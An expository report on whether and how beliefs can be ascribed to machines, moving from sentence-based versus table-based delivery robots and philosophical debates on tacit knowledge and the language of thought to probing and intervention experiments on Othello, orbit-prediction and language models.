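We can't find out which is right by observing more of its choices. If the robot gets evidence about the lock and revises its probabilities by the usual rule, both accounts predict that it will change its mind at exactly the same point. To choose between them, we need independent information about what it values. We can usually assume that people have familiar desires, which may be one reason we seldom notice the ambiguity in them. We may have to find the numbers in an unfamiliar machine's memory.

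### Two robots that avoid Door 3

We can build a small version of Block's machine for the office building. Suppose one floor has 20 places where a robot may stop, and Door 3 is always locked. A sentence robot stores the sentence Locked(Door3), the rule about locked doors, and a list of which places connect, and it infers a route for each delivery. A table robot stores a table instead of these sentences. The table gives the next place to go for each of the 20 × 19 = 380 pairs of current place and destination. An engineer filled it in by having the sentence robot plan every trip and copying down the first move of each.

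The two robots make the same deliveries by the same routes. An onlooker would say of either, "It believes that Door 3 is locked, so it takes the back corridor." At the knowledge level, they are the same agent. Suppose that 60 of the 380 entries would be different if the door were unlocked.

The two robots behave differently when damaged. If a fault erases Locked(Door3), and the program treats doors as unlocked unless a sentence marks them as locked, the sentence robot changes its next move in all 60 cases. We can describe this by saying that it no longer believes the door is locked. If a fault changes one entry in the table, the table robot may set off from the lift towards Door 3, reach the next place, where an entry sends it back to the lift, and shuttle between the two until someone stops it. It behaves as before on every other trip, and no plausible change of belief describes this pattern.

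Suppose instead that the caretaker unlocks Door 3 for good. An engineer can update the sentence robot by deleting one sentence. Nils Nilsson, whom Kirsh quotes, also valued declarative sentences for being easy to modify. To update the table, the engineer has to find and change 60 entries. If she lets the robot learn them by trial and error, then halfway through the learning it will use the door on some trips and avoid it on others, and we won't be able to predict its route by saying either that it believes the door is locked or that it believes the door is unlocked.

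Learning can also make the robots more alike. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich distinguished learning that changes what we should say a system knows from learning that only makes it more efficient. If the sentence robot saves each move it works out, it will get faster without knowing anything new. It may eventually save all 380 moves and stop consulting its sentences. If the caretaker then unlocks Door 3 and the engineer deletes Locked(Door3) but forgets to clear the saved moves, the robot will keep avoiding the door.

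The robots also differ when they are asked to visit all the locked doors at night and check that they are shut. The sentence robot can search its database for sentences of the form Locked(x). The table robot has no such sentences to search, and its entries would be the same if builders had replaced Door 3 with a wall. Everything it can do therefore fits both "It believes that Door 3 is locked" and "It believes that there is a wall there."

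The table is feasible only because so little changes on this floor. If each of ten doors could be locked or unlocked, the table would need 380 × 2¹⁰ = 389,120 entries, while the sentence robot would need at most ten sentences about locks. The more varied the conditions in which an ascription has succeeded, the less likely it is that the robot is using a table.

If an ascription is useful, we can therefore expect similar behaviour in similar conditions. Someone who wants to predict which way either robot will take tonight's parcel can say that it believes Door 3 is locked. If she plans to have the door unlocked tomorrow, she should first find out which robot she has, by looking at its memory or giving it a job nobody prepared it for.

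## Does the ascription match the machine's causal structure?

The sentence robot and the table robot take the same routes, but only the sentence robot has a single state that keeps it away from Door 3 on every trip. On a stricter view of ascription, this difference determines whether the beliefs we ascribe describe the inside of a machine. Each belief must have its own cause, and that cause must help produce everything we explain by the belief. Philosophers developed this view while debating what speakers know of their own language.

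### A hundred sentences or twenty words

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans described a language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. Fa means that John is bald, Fb that Harry is bald, and Ga that John is happy. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) compares three theories of this language, all of which give every sentence the same meaning:

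- T1 is a list of the 100 sentences with their meanings.
- T2 gives the meanings of the ten names and the ten predicates, and adds one rule for combining them.
- T3 has no separate rule. Each of its ten entries for predicates also states how to combine that predicate with a name.

A speaker who relies on T1 sounds just like one who relies on T2 in conversation, but the two learn and forget differently. Williams (2012) points out in *Davidson on reference* that someone who knows the language word by word and forgets what one name refers to stops understanding ten sentences. If she learns a new name, she immediately understands ten new sentences. Someone who has learned each sentence separately shows neither pattern.

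This evidence can be very strong. Suppose an injury removes ten sentences at random from a speaker who stores all 100 separately. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten sentences from 100, and the ten share a single name or a single predicate in only 20 of them. The chance of such a loss is therefore about 1 in 870 billion.

Evans proposed that a speaker who tacitly knows T2 has a separate disposition for each word. Tacit knowledge in this sense requires more than tacit information in Dennett's sense, which only has to be built into how a system works. But Evans denied that this tacit knowledge is belief, and the philosopher Crispin Wright retold his reasons with the example of a rat. After a food has made it sick, the rat avoids that food. We might say that it believes the food is poisonous, but it can use this "belief" only to avoid the food. A person with the same belief might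 warn her family or poison them, swallow a little each day to build up resistance, or take just enough to get out of an obligation. Her belief can serve indefinitely many projects because it combines with her other beliefs and desires. A speaker can use tacit knowledge of what a name means only to speak and understand the language.

By this standard, the delivery robot's battery register resembles the rat, because it can only send the robot to the charger. Locked(Door3) is closer to a belief, since the robot can combine it with new facts.

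### A common cause and its imitations

T2 uses its entry for the name a to derive the meanings of ten sentences. In Martin Davies's more exact version of the test, a speaker tacitly knows that entry only if a single state of hers helps to cause her understanding of all ten. Philosophers call this requirement the mirror constraint because the causes in the speaker must mirror the derivations in the theory.

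Davies also saw that a list could imitate the right pattern of losses. A speaker might store the 100 meanings separately in a ten-by-ten block of memory cells, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. The cells need two nutrients, one supplied along the rows and the other along the columns. If the supply to row a fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John, just as if she had forgotten one word. These losses have a common cause, but the nutrient has nothing to do with John. Davies concluded that the supply is not sensitive to the information in the cells.

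He therefore looked at how speakers revise what they know as well as how they lose it. Suppose the speaker discovers that a refers to Jack, not John. With T2, she changes one entry and so reinterprets ten sentences, whereas no change in the nutrients would rewrite ten memory cells. Revision also separates T2 from T3. If she discovers that combining a predicate with a name describes how the person was yesterday, with T2 she changes one rule and reinterprets all 100 sentences. With T3 she has to change ten entries, and correcting only the one for F would leave 90 sentences unchanged.

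*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that revision settles the matter, because someone might think of a better imitation. We can easily build one by giving the table robot a compiler that recalculates all 380 entries whenever someone reports that a door has been locked or unlocked. One report about Door 3 then changes all 60 moves that it should. But while the robot is driving, separate entries still control separate moves. The robot and its compiler together pass the revision test, although the table alone fails it.

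### Testing the delivery robot

An engineer can apply the test to the delivery robot by listing what it does because Door 3 is locked and looking for the state behind each item. She then deletes Locked(Door3), so that the program treats the door as unlocked, and observes what changes. Suppose she gets these results:

| What the robot does | State responsible | After she deletes Locked(Door3) |
|---|---|---|
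| Plans new trips along the back corridor | Locked(Door3) | Plans them through Door 3 |
| Says "yes" when a visitor asks if Door 3 is locked | Locked(Door3) | Says "no" |
| Includes Door 3 in its night check of locked doors | Locked(Door3) | Leaves Door 3 out |
| Takes the back corridor on the morning post round | A saved route | No change |
| Slows down near the doorway | High probabilities in the occupancy grid | No change |

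The robot's slowing down near the doorway is not really an exception. A shut door is solid whether or not it is locked, so the engineer should explain the slowing by a different belief, that something is in the way.

The post round is a real exception, because the robot follows a saved route and no longer consults the sentence. The ascription "It believes that Door 3 is locked" therefore identifies the present cause of three of the remaining four behaviours. To make it fit all four, the engineer could program the robot to discard a saved route whenever a sentence used to plan it disappears.

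The stricter view also requires different beliefs to have different causes. Suppose another robot has a single bit for night mode and treats every door on the floor as locked while the bit is 1. At midnight, we might say that it believes Door 3 is locked and that it believes Door 4 is locked, but nobody can remove one belief without removing the other. Saying that it believes all the doors are locked predicts the same behaviour and matches the machine better.

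### Fodor's argument from systematicity

Evans's example concerns knowledge of language. Jerry Fodor argued that thoughts themselves have parts that recur, as words do, and that we therefore think in an internal language, the language of thought. His argument starts from systematicity, the fact that certain abilities come together. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* sets it out in steps:

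1. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". The explanation is that both sentences are built from the same parts.
2. The function of language is to express thought, so to understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it normally conveys.
3. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can therefore think that Mary loves John.
4. The best explanation is that these thoughts also consist of shared parts, so there is a language of thought.

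A robot that stores Behind(Trolley1,Trolley2) can store Behind(Trolley2,Trolley1) by swapping two symbols. But a robot with only a labelled map can also represent both situations by swapping two markers. The ability to represent both is therefore a reason to look for recurring parts in the machine, but those parts need not form sentences.

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned systematicity into a challenge to connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple connected units. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. Either networks cannot explain why thought is systematic, and so do not provide an adequate theory of the mind, or they explain it by implementing a language of thought, and so do not provide an alternative to one. A connectionist can escape by finding a network that is systematic without implementing a language of thought. *Explainability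 Through Systematicity* (2025) distinguishes four senses of "systematicity" and argues that the supposed conflict with connectionism disappears, but a "hard" form of the challenge remains.

McDermott also noticed that Fodor's examples of inference in the language of thought were all deductively valid, although such inferences must be comparatively rare. Even working out the grammar of a sentence can go wrong, so a useful internal language would have to serve processes that sometimes make mistakes.

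### Six properties of a language of thought

In *The Best Game in Town* (2022), Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum restated the hypothesis without relying much on systematicity. They accepted that maps, images and other formats can have structure, and listed six properties that make a format more like a language. This report adds the robot examples.

| Property | In the robot's database | Could a format without sentences have it? |
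|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Locked and Door3 are separate symbols | Yes, for example an unordered set of labels |
| Independence of roles and fillers | Trolley1 is the same symbol whether it comes first or second after Behind | Not fully in a map, where moving a marker also changes what it represents about location |
| Predicate and argument | Locked applies to Door3, and the result is true or false | Perhaps never in maps and pictures, which are more or less accurate |
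| Logical operators | ¬ and → | Yes, if we attach "not" or "or" to whole maps |
| Automatic use in many inferences | The planner and the night check both use Locked(Door3) | Partly, since a program could infer map B from "map A or map B" and "not map A" |
| Abstract content | Locked(Door3) leaves open what kind of lock it is | Yes, the single bit beside Door 3 does too |

In a picture of a pink square, the same part represents both the colour and the shape, so the picture lacks the discrete constituents that a sentence has. Some networks come closer to a language by using a mathematical operation, the tensor product, to bind a representation of a role to a representation of whatever fills it. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues regard this as a simulation of sentence structure, because the original elements do not keep their identity in the result.

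Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim that the six properties of a language of thought tend to occur together, so finding some of them in a mind makes the others more likely. They support this with research on perception, on infants and animals, and on quick, intuitive judgement in adults. They do not require a language of thought to have all six properties, and allow that perhaps none is strictly necessary. They also grant that the same mind may use images and networks.

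The claim is less helpful for machines. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think the properties evolved together because each adds to what a mind can express, but an engineer can build in one property and leave out the rest, as someone did by attaching "not" to a map. She should therefore test a robot for each property separately.

### Two networks that judge sentences about animals

In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, Davies argued that our ordinary conception of ourselves as thinkers supports a language of thought, and so at least appears to conflict with connectionism. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) went further in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, arguing that if a certain kind of network turns out to be the right model of human belief, there are no beliefs.

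Their argument starts from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. They hold that folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause behaviour and other beliefs. Functionally discrete states can be gained or lost one at a time. For example, Henry may wake up from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

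Such states can also be active on one occasion and idle on another. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. When he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have used either belief or both. According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology assumes that there is usually a fact about which beliefs he used.

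They then trained a small network, Network A, to judge whether 16 sentences were true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). Sixteen input units received each sentence as a string of 0s and 1s, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The input units fed four hidden units, which fed a single output unit. Each hidden unit and the output unit multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights, added the results to a constant called a bias, and used the total to set its activity level. The network had 68 weights and 5 biases.

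A standard learning procedure adjusted these 73 numbers until the output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true sentences and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones. Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no separate part of B corresponded to the added sentence, which would be easy to find in a database. The researchers also thought it made no sense to ask whether A's information about dogs' fur was active when it judged a sentence about fish, because every judgement used many of the same weights. They added that networks that store "Dogs have fur" vary endlessly and have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe.

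Network A correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", though it was trained on neither. A list of the 16 training sentences could not have produced these answers. By Evans's standard, this is some evidence that the network used information about cats, legs and scales in more than one judgement, but the evidence is weak because a network answering at random would get both right a quarter of the time.

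The conclusion applies only to networks that spread their information widely, whose hidden units do not stand for anything we can easily name, and which researchers offer as models of thinking itself. A network that merely showed how the brain implements a database of beliefs would not count against the existence of beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether the models they described were correct, but if they were, beliefs would turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid that chemists once thought was heat.

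### Separate states in the same numbers

One reply is that discrete states can exist at a higher level of description, even if no weight or unit corresponds to a single belief. Ramsey and colleagues discuss a word processor, which may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory. Someone who knows how the program works can still erase that sentence and leave the others untouched.

In that example, each memory location belongs to one sentence, but states can be separate even when they share every location. Suppose a robot uses two numbers, m₁ and m₂, to record whether Doors 3 and 4 are locked. Both numbers start at 0. When Door 3 is locked, the robot adds 1 to both numbers. When Door 4 is locked, the robot adds 1 to m₁ and subtracts 1 from m₂.

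| Locked doors | m₁ | m₂ | (m₁ + m₂)/2 | (m₁ − m₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Door 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither number records the status of a single door, and an engineer who saw only m₁ = 1 could not tell which door was locked. But half the sum of the two numbers always gives the status of Door 3, and half their difference always gives that of Door 4. When someone unlocks Door 3, the robot subtracts 1 from both numbers, which leaves its information about Door 4 unchanged. Information can therefore be spread over many numbers and still be functionally discrete.

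Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their networks might contain a hidden code of this kind, and that finding it would seriously undermine their argument. They thought critics had to show that such a code was likely, not just possible. That was a fair demand, but the claim that the networks lack discrete states still amounts to a report that nobody had found any. They had looked at the weights of two networks and had no general proof.

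Some critics suggested that a belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives the corresponding sentence. Network A's pattern for "Dogs have fur" was (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs outlast activity. People believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials and seldom think about it, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. Other critics identified the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that, on this view, it makes no sense to say that Clouseau used his belief about the train and not the one about the hotel.

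This reply succeeds for Network A, but Network A only receives one sentence and gives one verdict. It never draws an inference in several steps, so it has no occasion to use one belief and ignore another. In a network that reached a conclusion through a series of states, we could look for the pattern that goes with "The train is out of service". If that pattern occurred, and blocking it would have prevented the conclusion, the belief about the train was active. If only the pattern for the hotel occurred, the belief about the train was idle, though the network was still disposed to produce the train pattern on another occasion. A network could therefore have lasting beliefs and use only some of them in reaching a particular conclusion.

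### What ordinary talk of belief requires

Another reply is that folk psychology does not assume discrete states. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* grants that folk psychology is a theory of inner causes, but argues that it assumes much less about how the mind works than Ramsey and colleagues claim. On such a view, someone who says that Henry believes the keys are in the refrigerator takes no position on whether a separate part of Henry's brain holds that belief.

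Ordinary talk of belief is sometimes about separate causes. In an example from Ramsey and colleagues, Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. We can ask which desire took her there and expect an answer. An employment tribunal may have to ask whether a manager dismissed a woman because he believed she was stealing or because he believed she was pregnant. But people make such distinctions for a few beliefs at a time, when something depends on the answer. They do not assume that every one of a person's countless beliefs can operate separately from the rest.

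Even if folk psychology did assume this, it might be wrong about beliefs without being wrong that they exist. Early astronomers were badly mistaken about the planets, but the planets were real. Ramsey and colleagues quote the philosopher William Lycan, who was willing to give up large parts of our ordinary theory of belief and still say that "belief" refers to some inner state that carries information. They object that by this standard phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would also exist, since we could say it was really oxygen. But they have no general rule for deciding whether a mistaken theory is about something real or something that doesn't exist, and they admit that it is a judgement call.

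McCarthy's criteria could still favour ascribing to Network A the belief that dogs have fur, so for a machine the argument supports a more limited conclusion than that there are no beliefs. If the network has no separable state for that sentence, we can use the ascription to predict its answer, but we should not expect to find something we can delete to change only that answer.

### Measuring the fit

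A graded standard is more useful than a requirement that each belief have its own perfectly separate cause. An engineer can change the state that she thinks corresponds to a belief, then count how many of the expected effects follow and how many other effects occur. The strict requirement would put Network A in the same class as a look-up table, even though Network A gave correct answers to sentences it had not been trained on. It would also rule out ascribing a belief about Door 3 to the delivery robot because of one saved route.

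On the floor with 20 stopping places, 60 of the 380 possible moves should change when the caretaker unlocks Door 3, and the other 320 should stay the same. The table compares four robots: the sentence robot, the table robot, a sentence robot that has saved 45 of the 60 moves, and a robot controlled by a trained network. The numbers for the network robot are invented.

| Robot | What the engineer does | Changes among the 60 moves | Changes among the other 320 |
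|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence robot | Deletes Locked(Door3) | 60 | 0 |
| Sentence robot with 45 saved moves | Deletes Locked(Door3) | 15 | 0 |
| Table robot | Corrects one entry | 1 | 0 |
| Network robot | Trains it briefly on "Door 3 is unlocked" | 50 | 12 |

The engineer could get a perfect score for the table robot by correcting all 60 entries. But she would have to work out every new move herself, so the score would measure what she knows about the door. The change tests the robot only if she can specify it without knowing the 60 answers in advance.

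For the network robot, "It now believes that Door 3 is unlocked" correctly predicts a change in five-sixths of the moves that ought to change. It does not explain why 12 of the other moves, about 4%, also changed. That may be good enough for predicting which way tonight's parcel will go, but not for guaranteeing that the robot will stay out of a particular room.

Planning routes is also only one use of the information. Evans's rat could do just one thing with what it had learned about the food. Similarly, a network might change all 60 moves correctly but still include Door 3 in its night check of locked doors. The engineer should therefore repeat the count for other jobs, preferably including some that nobody trained the robot to do.

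## What experiments on trained neural networks show

The numbers for the network robot were made up, but researchers have run similar tests on real networks with millions of weights. They look for an internal state that corresponds to a sentence such as "this square is empty", change that state, and check whether the network's output changes as we would expect from the sentence.

### Reading a state with a probe

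A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. The network's own weights stay fixed. For a yes-or-no question, a linear probe multiplies the activations x by a set of weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Suppose one layer of a robot's network produces only two numbers, x₁ and x₂. An engineer records them four times and trains a probe, which ends up with weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −3.

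| Door 3 | Activations | x₁ + x₂ − 3 | Probability of "locked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | (2, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Locked | (3, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Unlocked | (1, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Unlocked | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |

The probe is right every time, so the two numbers contain information about the door. But the robot may not use both numbers, as the probe does. Suppose its later layers ignore x₂ and stop the robot whenever x₁ is above 1.5. If the engineer changes (2, 3) to (2, 0), the probe's probability of "locked" falls to 0.27, but the robot still stops.

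She gets a different result if she subtracts 2 from both numbers, which moves the activations along the probe's direction. They become (0, 1), the probability falls to 0.12, and the robot drives on. The probe therefore detects something that controls the robot, although half of her change had no effect. She would have to change x₁ and x₂ separately to find out which half mattered.

### The board inside an Othello network

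The best-known experiments of this kind concern Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network to continue lists of Othello moves such as "D6, C4". The lists came from 20 million games of random legal moves and contained nothing about the board, the colours or the rules. The network's top choice of move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and only 0.01% of the time afterwards. To check that it had not memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's error rate on games it had not seen was only 0.02%.

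Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe now needs three scores, one for each answer, and the probability of answer i is

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃),

where each score z is a weighted sum of the 512 activations in a layer. These probes did poorly, with errors on at least 20.4% of squares whichever layer they read. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks with a hidden layer of their own, made errors on as few as 1.7%.

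The researchers also probed a network with random weights. At best, linear probes got 26.7% of the board's squares wrong and nonlinear probes 25.4%, whereas always guessing "empty" would get 47% wrong. Even an untrained network's activations therefore carry a good deal of information about the board, because they preserve some information about the moves. The evidence that training had produced something new was the drop in nonlinear probe error, from 25.4% on the random network to 1.7% on the trained one.

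To find out whether the trained network used this information, Li and colleagues altered it. Suppose A4 holds a black disc, B4 a white one, and C4 is empty. Black can play C4, because this traps the disc on B4. If the researchers change the activations so that the probe reads B4 as black, the network should stop predicting C4, unless another line makes that move legal. They made such changes by repeatedly adjusting the activations x in the direction that brought the probe's reading closer to the altered board B′:

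x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α sets the step size. The researchers repeated this in each layer from the fourth onwards because later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board.

For each altered board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's top N predictions, and counted both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Changing the activations reduced the average from 2.68 errors per case to 0.12. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that the altered network predicted about 6 illegal moves in 100 cases. The average was only 0.06 errors on boards that no legal game could produce, and the network could not have learned those boards' legal moves by remembering similar games.

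This result is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, because researchers can change the state that corresponds to "The disc on B4 is black" without disturbing the rest of the represented board, and the predicted moves change accordingly. Ramsey and colleagues found no such separate states in their small network, which judged sentences about animals.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

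Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and concluded that it did. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, while linear probes for black and white reached only 75%.

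This example shows why the choice of words matters. Suppose one activation is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

| Disc | Turn | Activations | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | (1, 1) | Black |
| Yours | White | (−1, −1) | Black |
| Mine | White | (1, −1) | White |
| Yours | Black | (−1, 1) | White |

A linear probe for "mine" needs only the first number, but no linear probe can get the colour of all four points right. The two black points average to (0, 0), and so do the two white points, so any weighted sum gives both colours the same average score. That means it can't be positive for both black points and negative for both white ones. A nonlinear probe can get the colours right by combining the two numbers, but then the probe itself does some of the translation from "mine" to "black".

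Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two vocabularies, so "the disc on B4 is black" was accurate all along. McCarthy allowed the describer to choose an ascription language for convenience, and here both choices describe the same boards. But one matches the network's activations better than the other. Nanda and colleagues found a direction in the activations for each category and square, and could change the board the network represented by adding a multiple of that direction. Lindsey later used the same method to inject concepts.

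This one addition in each layer worked at least as well as the earlier method. When the researchers changed who owned a disc, the network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no change. When they erased a disc, the figures were 0.02, 0.11 and 2.73.

Nanda and colleagues found another category missing from the first probes, whether the latest move had flipped a disc. Subtracting the direction for "flipped" reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The researchers warned against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagined a network that models gravity and contains a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. We could describe the same neuron as a nonlinear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

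### Many rules for one board

Other networks trained on Othello also learn to represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board from the models with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar features of it.

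However, we can learn little from a record of the board about how a network works it out. The Othello network can't update the board after every move, as a person following the game would, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers in which to carry out successive steps. It also doesn't always work out the board before the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct list of legal moves increasingly appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Yet changing the network's record of the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with 0.11 errors per case compared with 1.99 when the record was left unchanged. They suggested that the network has several ways of reaching the same answer.

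In 2024, another group of researchers traced some of these routes and found what looked like a large collection of local rules. One neuron implements roughly this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, treat the discs on B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". The rule is often right, because a player who moves to A4 often captures discs along that row. When it is wrong, neurons in later layers usually correct the error. The rule applies only to those squares, so the network needs other neurons for the same arrangement one row up.

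A logician could state the rule for capturing discs in one sentence beginning "for every line of squares". The network appears to approximate the rule with hundreds of special cases, although the researchers could not rule out that it also contains a general method. Researchers can change the network's record of B4 by adding one vector, but they have found no single state that corresponds to the general rule. The ascription "it believes that B4 is mine" therefore has better support than "it believes that a trapped disc changes sides".

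### Orbits without a law of force

The difference between making correct predictions and having a general law is clearer in physics. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravitation, which says that the force between a planet and the sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that have nothing to do with predicting an orbit.

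In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked which of the two a trained network resembles. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position from coordinates alone, recorded at intervals of a week or six months. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999).

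The researchers then gave the network a little further training on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples, because the force follows directly from the masses and positions. They first provided 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. Next they trained it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was

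F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which does not include distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in every sample.

This comparison is not entirely even, because the comparison model received the planets' masses directly, while the network received only coordinates. A light planet's mass hardly affects its path, so the coordinates give little evidence of it, and some errors in the size of the force are to be expected. But the missing masses do not easily explain why three of the five formulas leave out the distance, which the network could work out from the coordinates. They also do not explain the poor results in our own solar system, where the examples of true forces covered the same planets.

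Vafa and colleagues also devised a general test called an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a few examples rather than reading its activations. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, trained the network on a small number of labelled games, and looked at its answers for other games. A network that generalises by board should give the same answer for any two games that have led to the same board, and often different answers for games that have led to different boards.

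On a scale from 0 to 1, a network trained to play Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to play therefore did not make the network more likely to use the board for a new task.

Part of the explanation is that the network tended to group together boards with the same legal moves. When trained to output the whole board, it often produced one with some wrong squares but exactly the same legal moves as the true board. A network that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need to distinguish between two such boards.

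These results are compatible with the interventions by Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues, which showed that their network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues found that training a network to predict moves does not automatically enable it to use that representation for other tasks. Evans's rat had the same limitation, since it could only avoid the food that had made it sick.

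Researchers are still investigating why the orbit network failed. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points out that the network did not form a representation of force even after training on 20 billion tokens, or units of training data. Vafa and colleagues mention a network that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, but its designers had built his laws of motion into its structure.

### Four standards for a language model's beliefs

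In Othello, researchers know the exact board position after each move and what the network ought to do with it. Nobody has a comparable list of the facts a large language model might represent or the ways it might use them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether an internal state represents a model's beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to varying degrees.

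Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about subjects on which the model has had good evidence, such as capital cities. Herrmann and Levinstein include this requirement because they want true beliefs to help explain why a model performs well. Their earlier tests had shown that accuracy is not enough. They tested a probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell developed to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true. Azaria and Mitchell's test sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

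We can see how this might happen in an imaginary model with two activations. The first is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The second is 1 when the sentence pairs a capital city with its country and −1 otherwise, regardless of whether the sentence contains "not".

| Sentence | Truth | Familiar pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rome is the capital of France | −1 | −1 | −2 |
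| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If researchers train a probe on only the first two sentences, those sentences don't determine which activation it should use. A probe that adds the activations gets both sentences right, but its score for each of the others is 0, which is no better than tossing a coin. Levinstein and Herrmann tried including other negated sentences in the training, and the probes still failed. Even if this had worked, the probes might have picked up a different property that correlates with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being something most Westerners believe.

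Coherence requires the readings for related sentences to fit together. If a probe gives "Door 3 is locked" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Door 3 is not locked" about 0.1. The probe should also work for combinations of sentences, and give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same probability as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. Collin Burns and colleagues used a form of coherence to find a model's beliefs without labelled examples, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, was unreliable when sentences contained negations.

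Coherence alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because truth is not the only coherent property. A probe that detects falsehood outputs 1 for every false sentence and 0 for every true one, so its outputs for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, as probabilities should. But it fails on conjunctions. If A is true and B is false, it gives A a probability of 0 and "A and B" a probability of 1, although a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. No coherence test can rule out a probe that detects what would be true in some other possible world, because the sentences true in that world are also consistent with one another.

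Uniformity requires the same method of reading a model's internal state to work across subjects, from cities to numbers. Researchers can use a method that does this to find out what a model believes about questions they can't answer themselves. The evidence so far is slightly discouraging. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false sentences about cities was different for positive and negative sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity serves the people studying the model. A model could track the truth well in many ways, and many theories of belief do not require any single internal representation.

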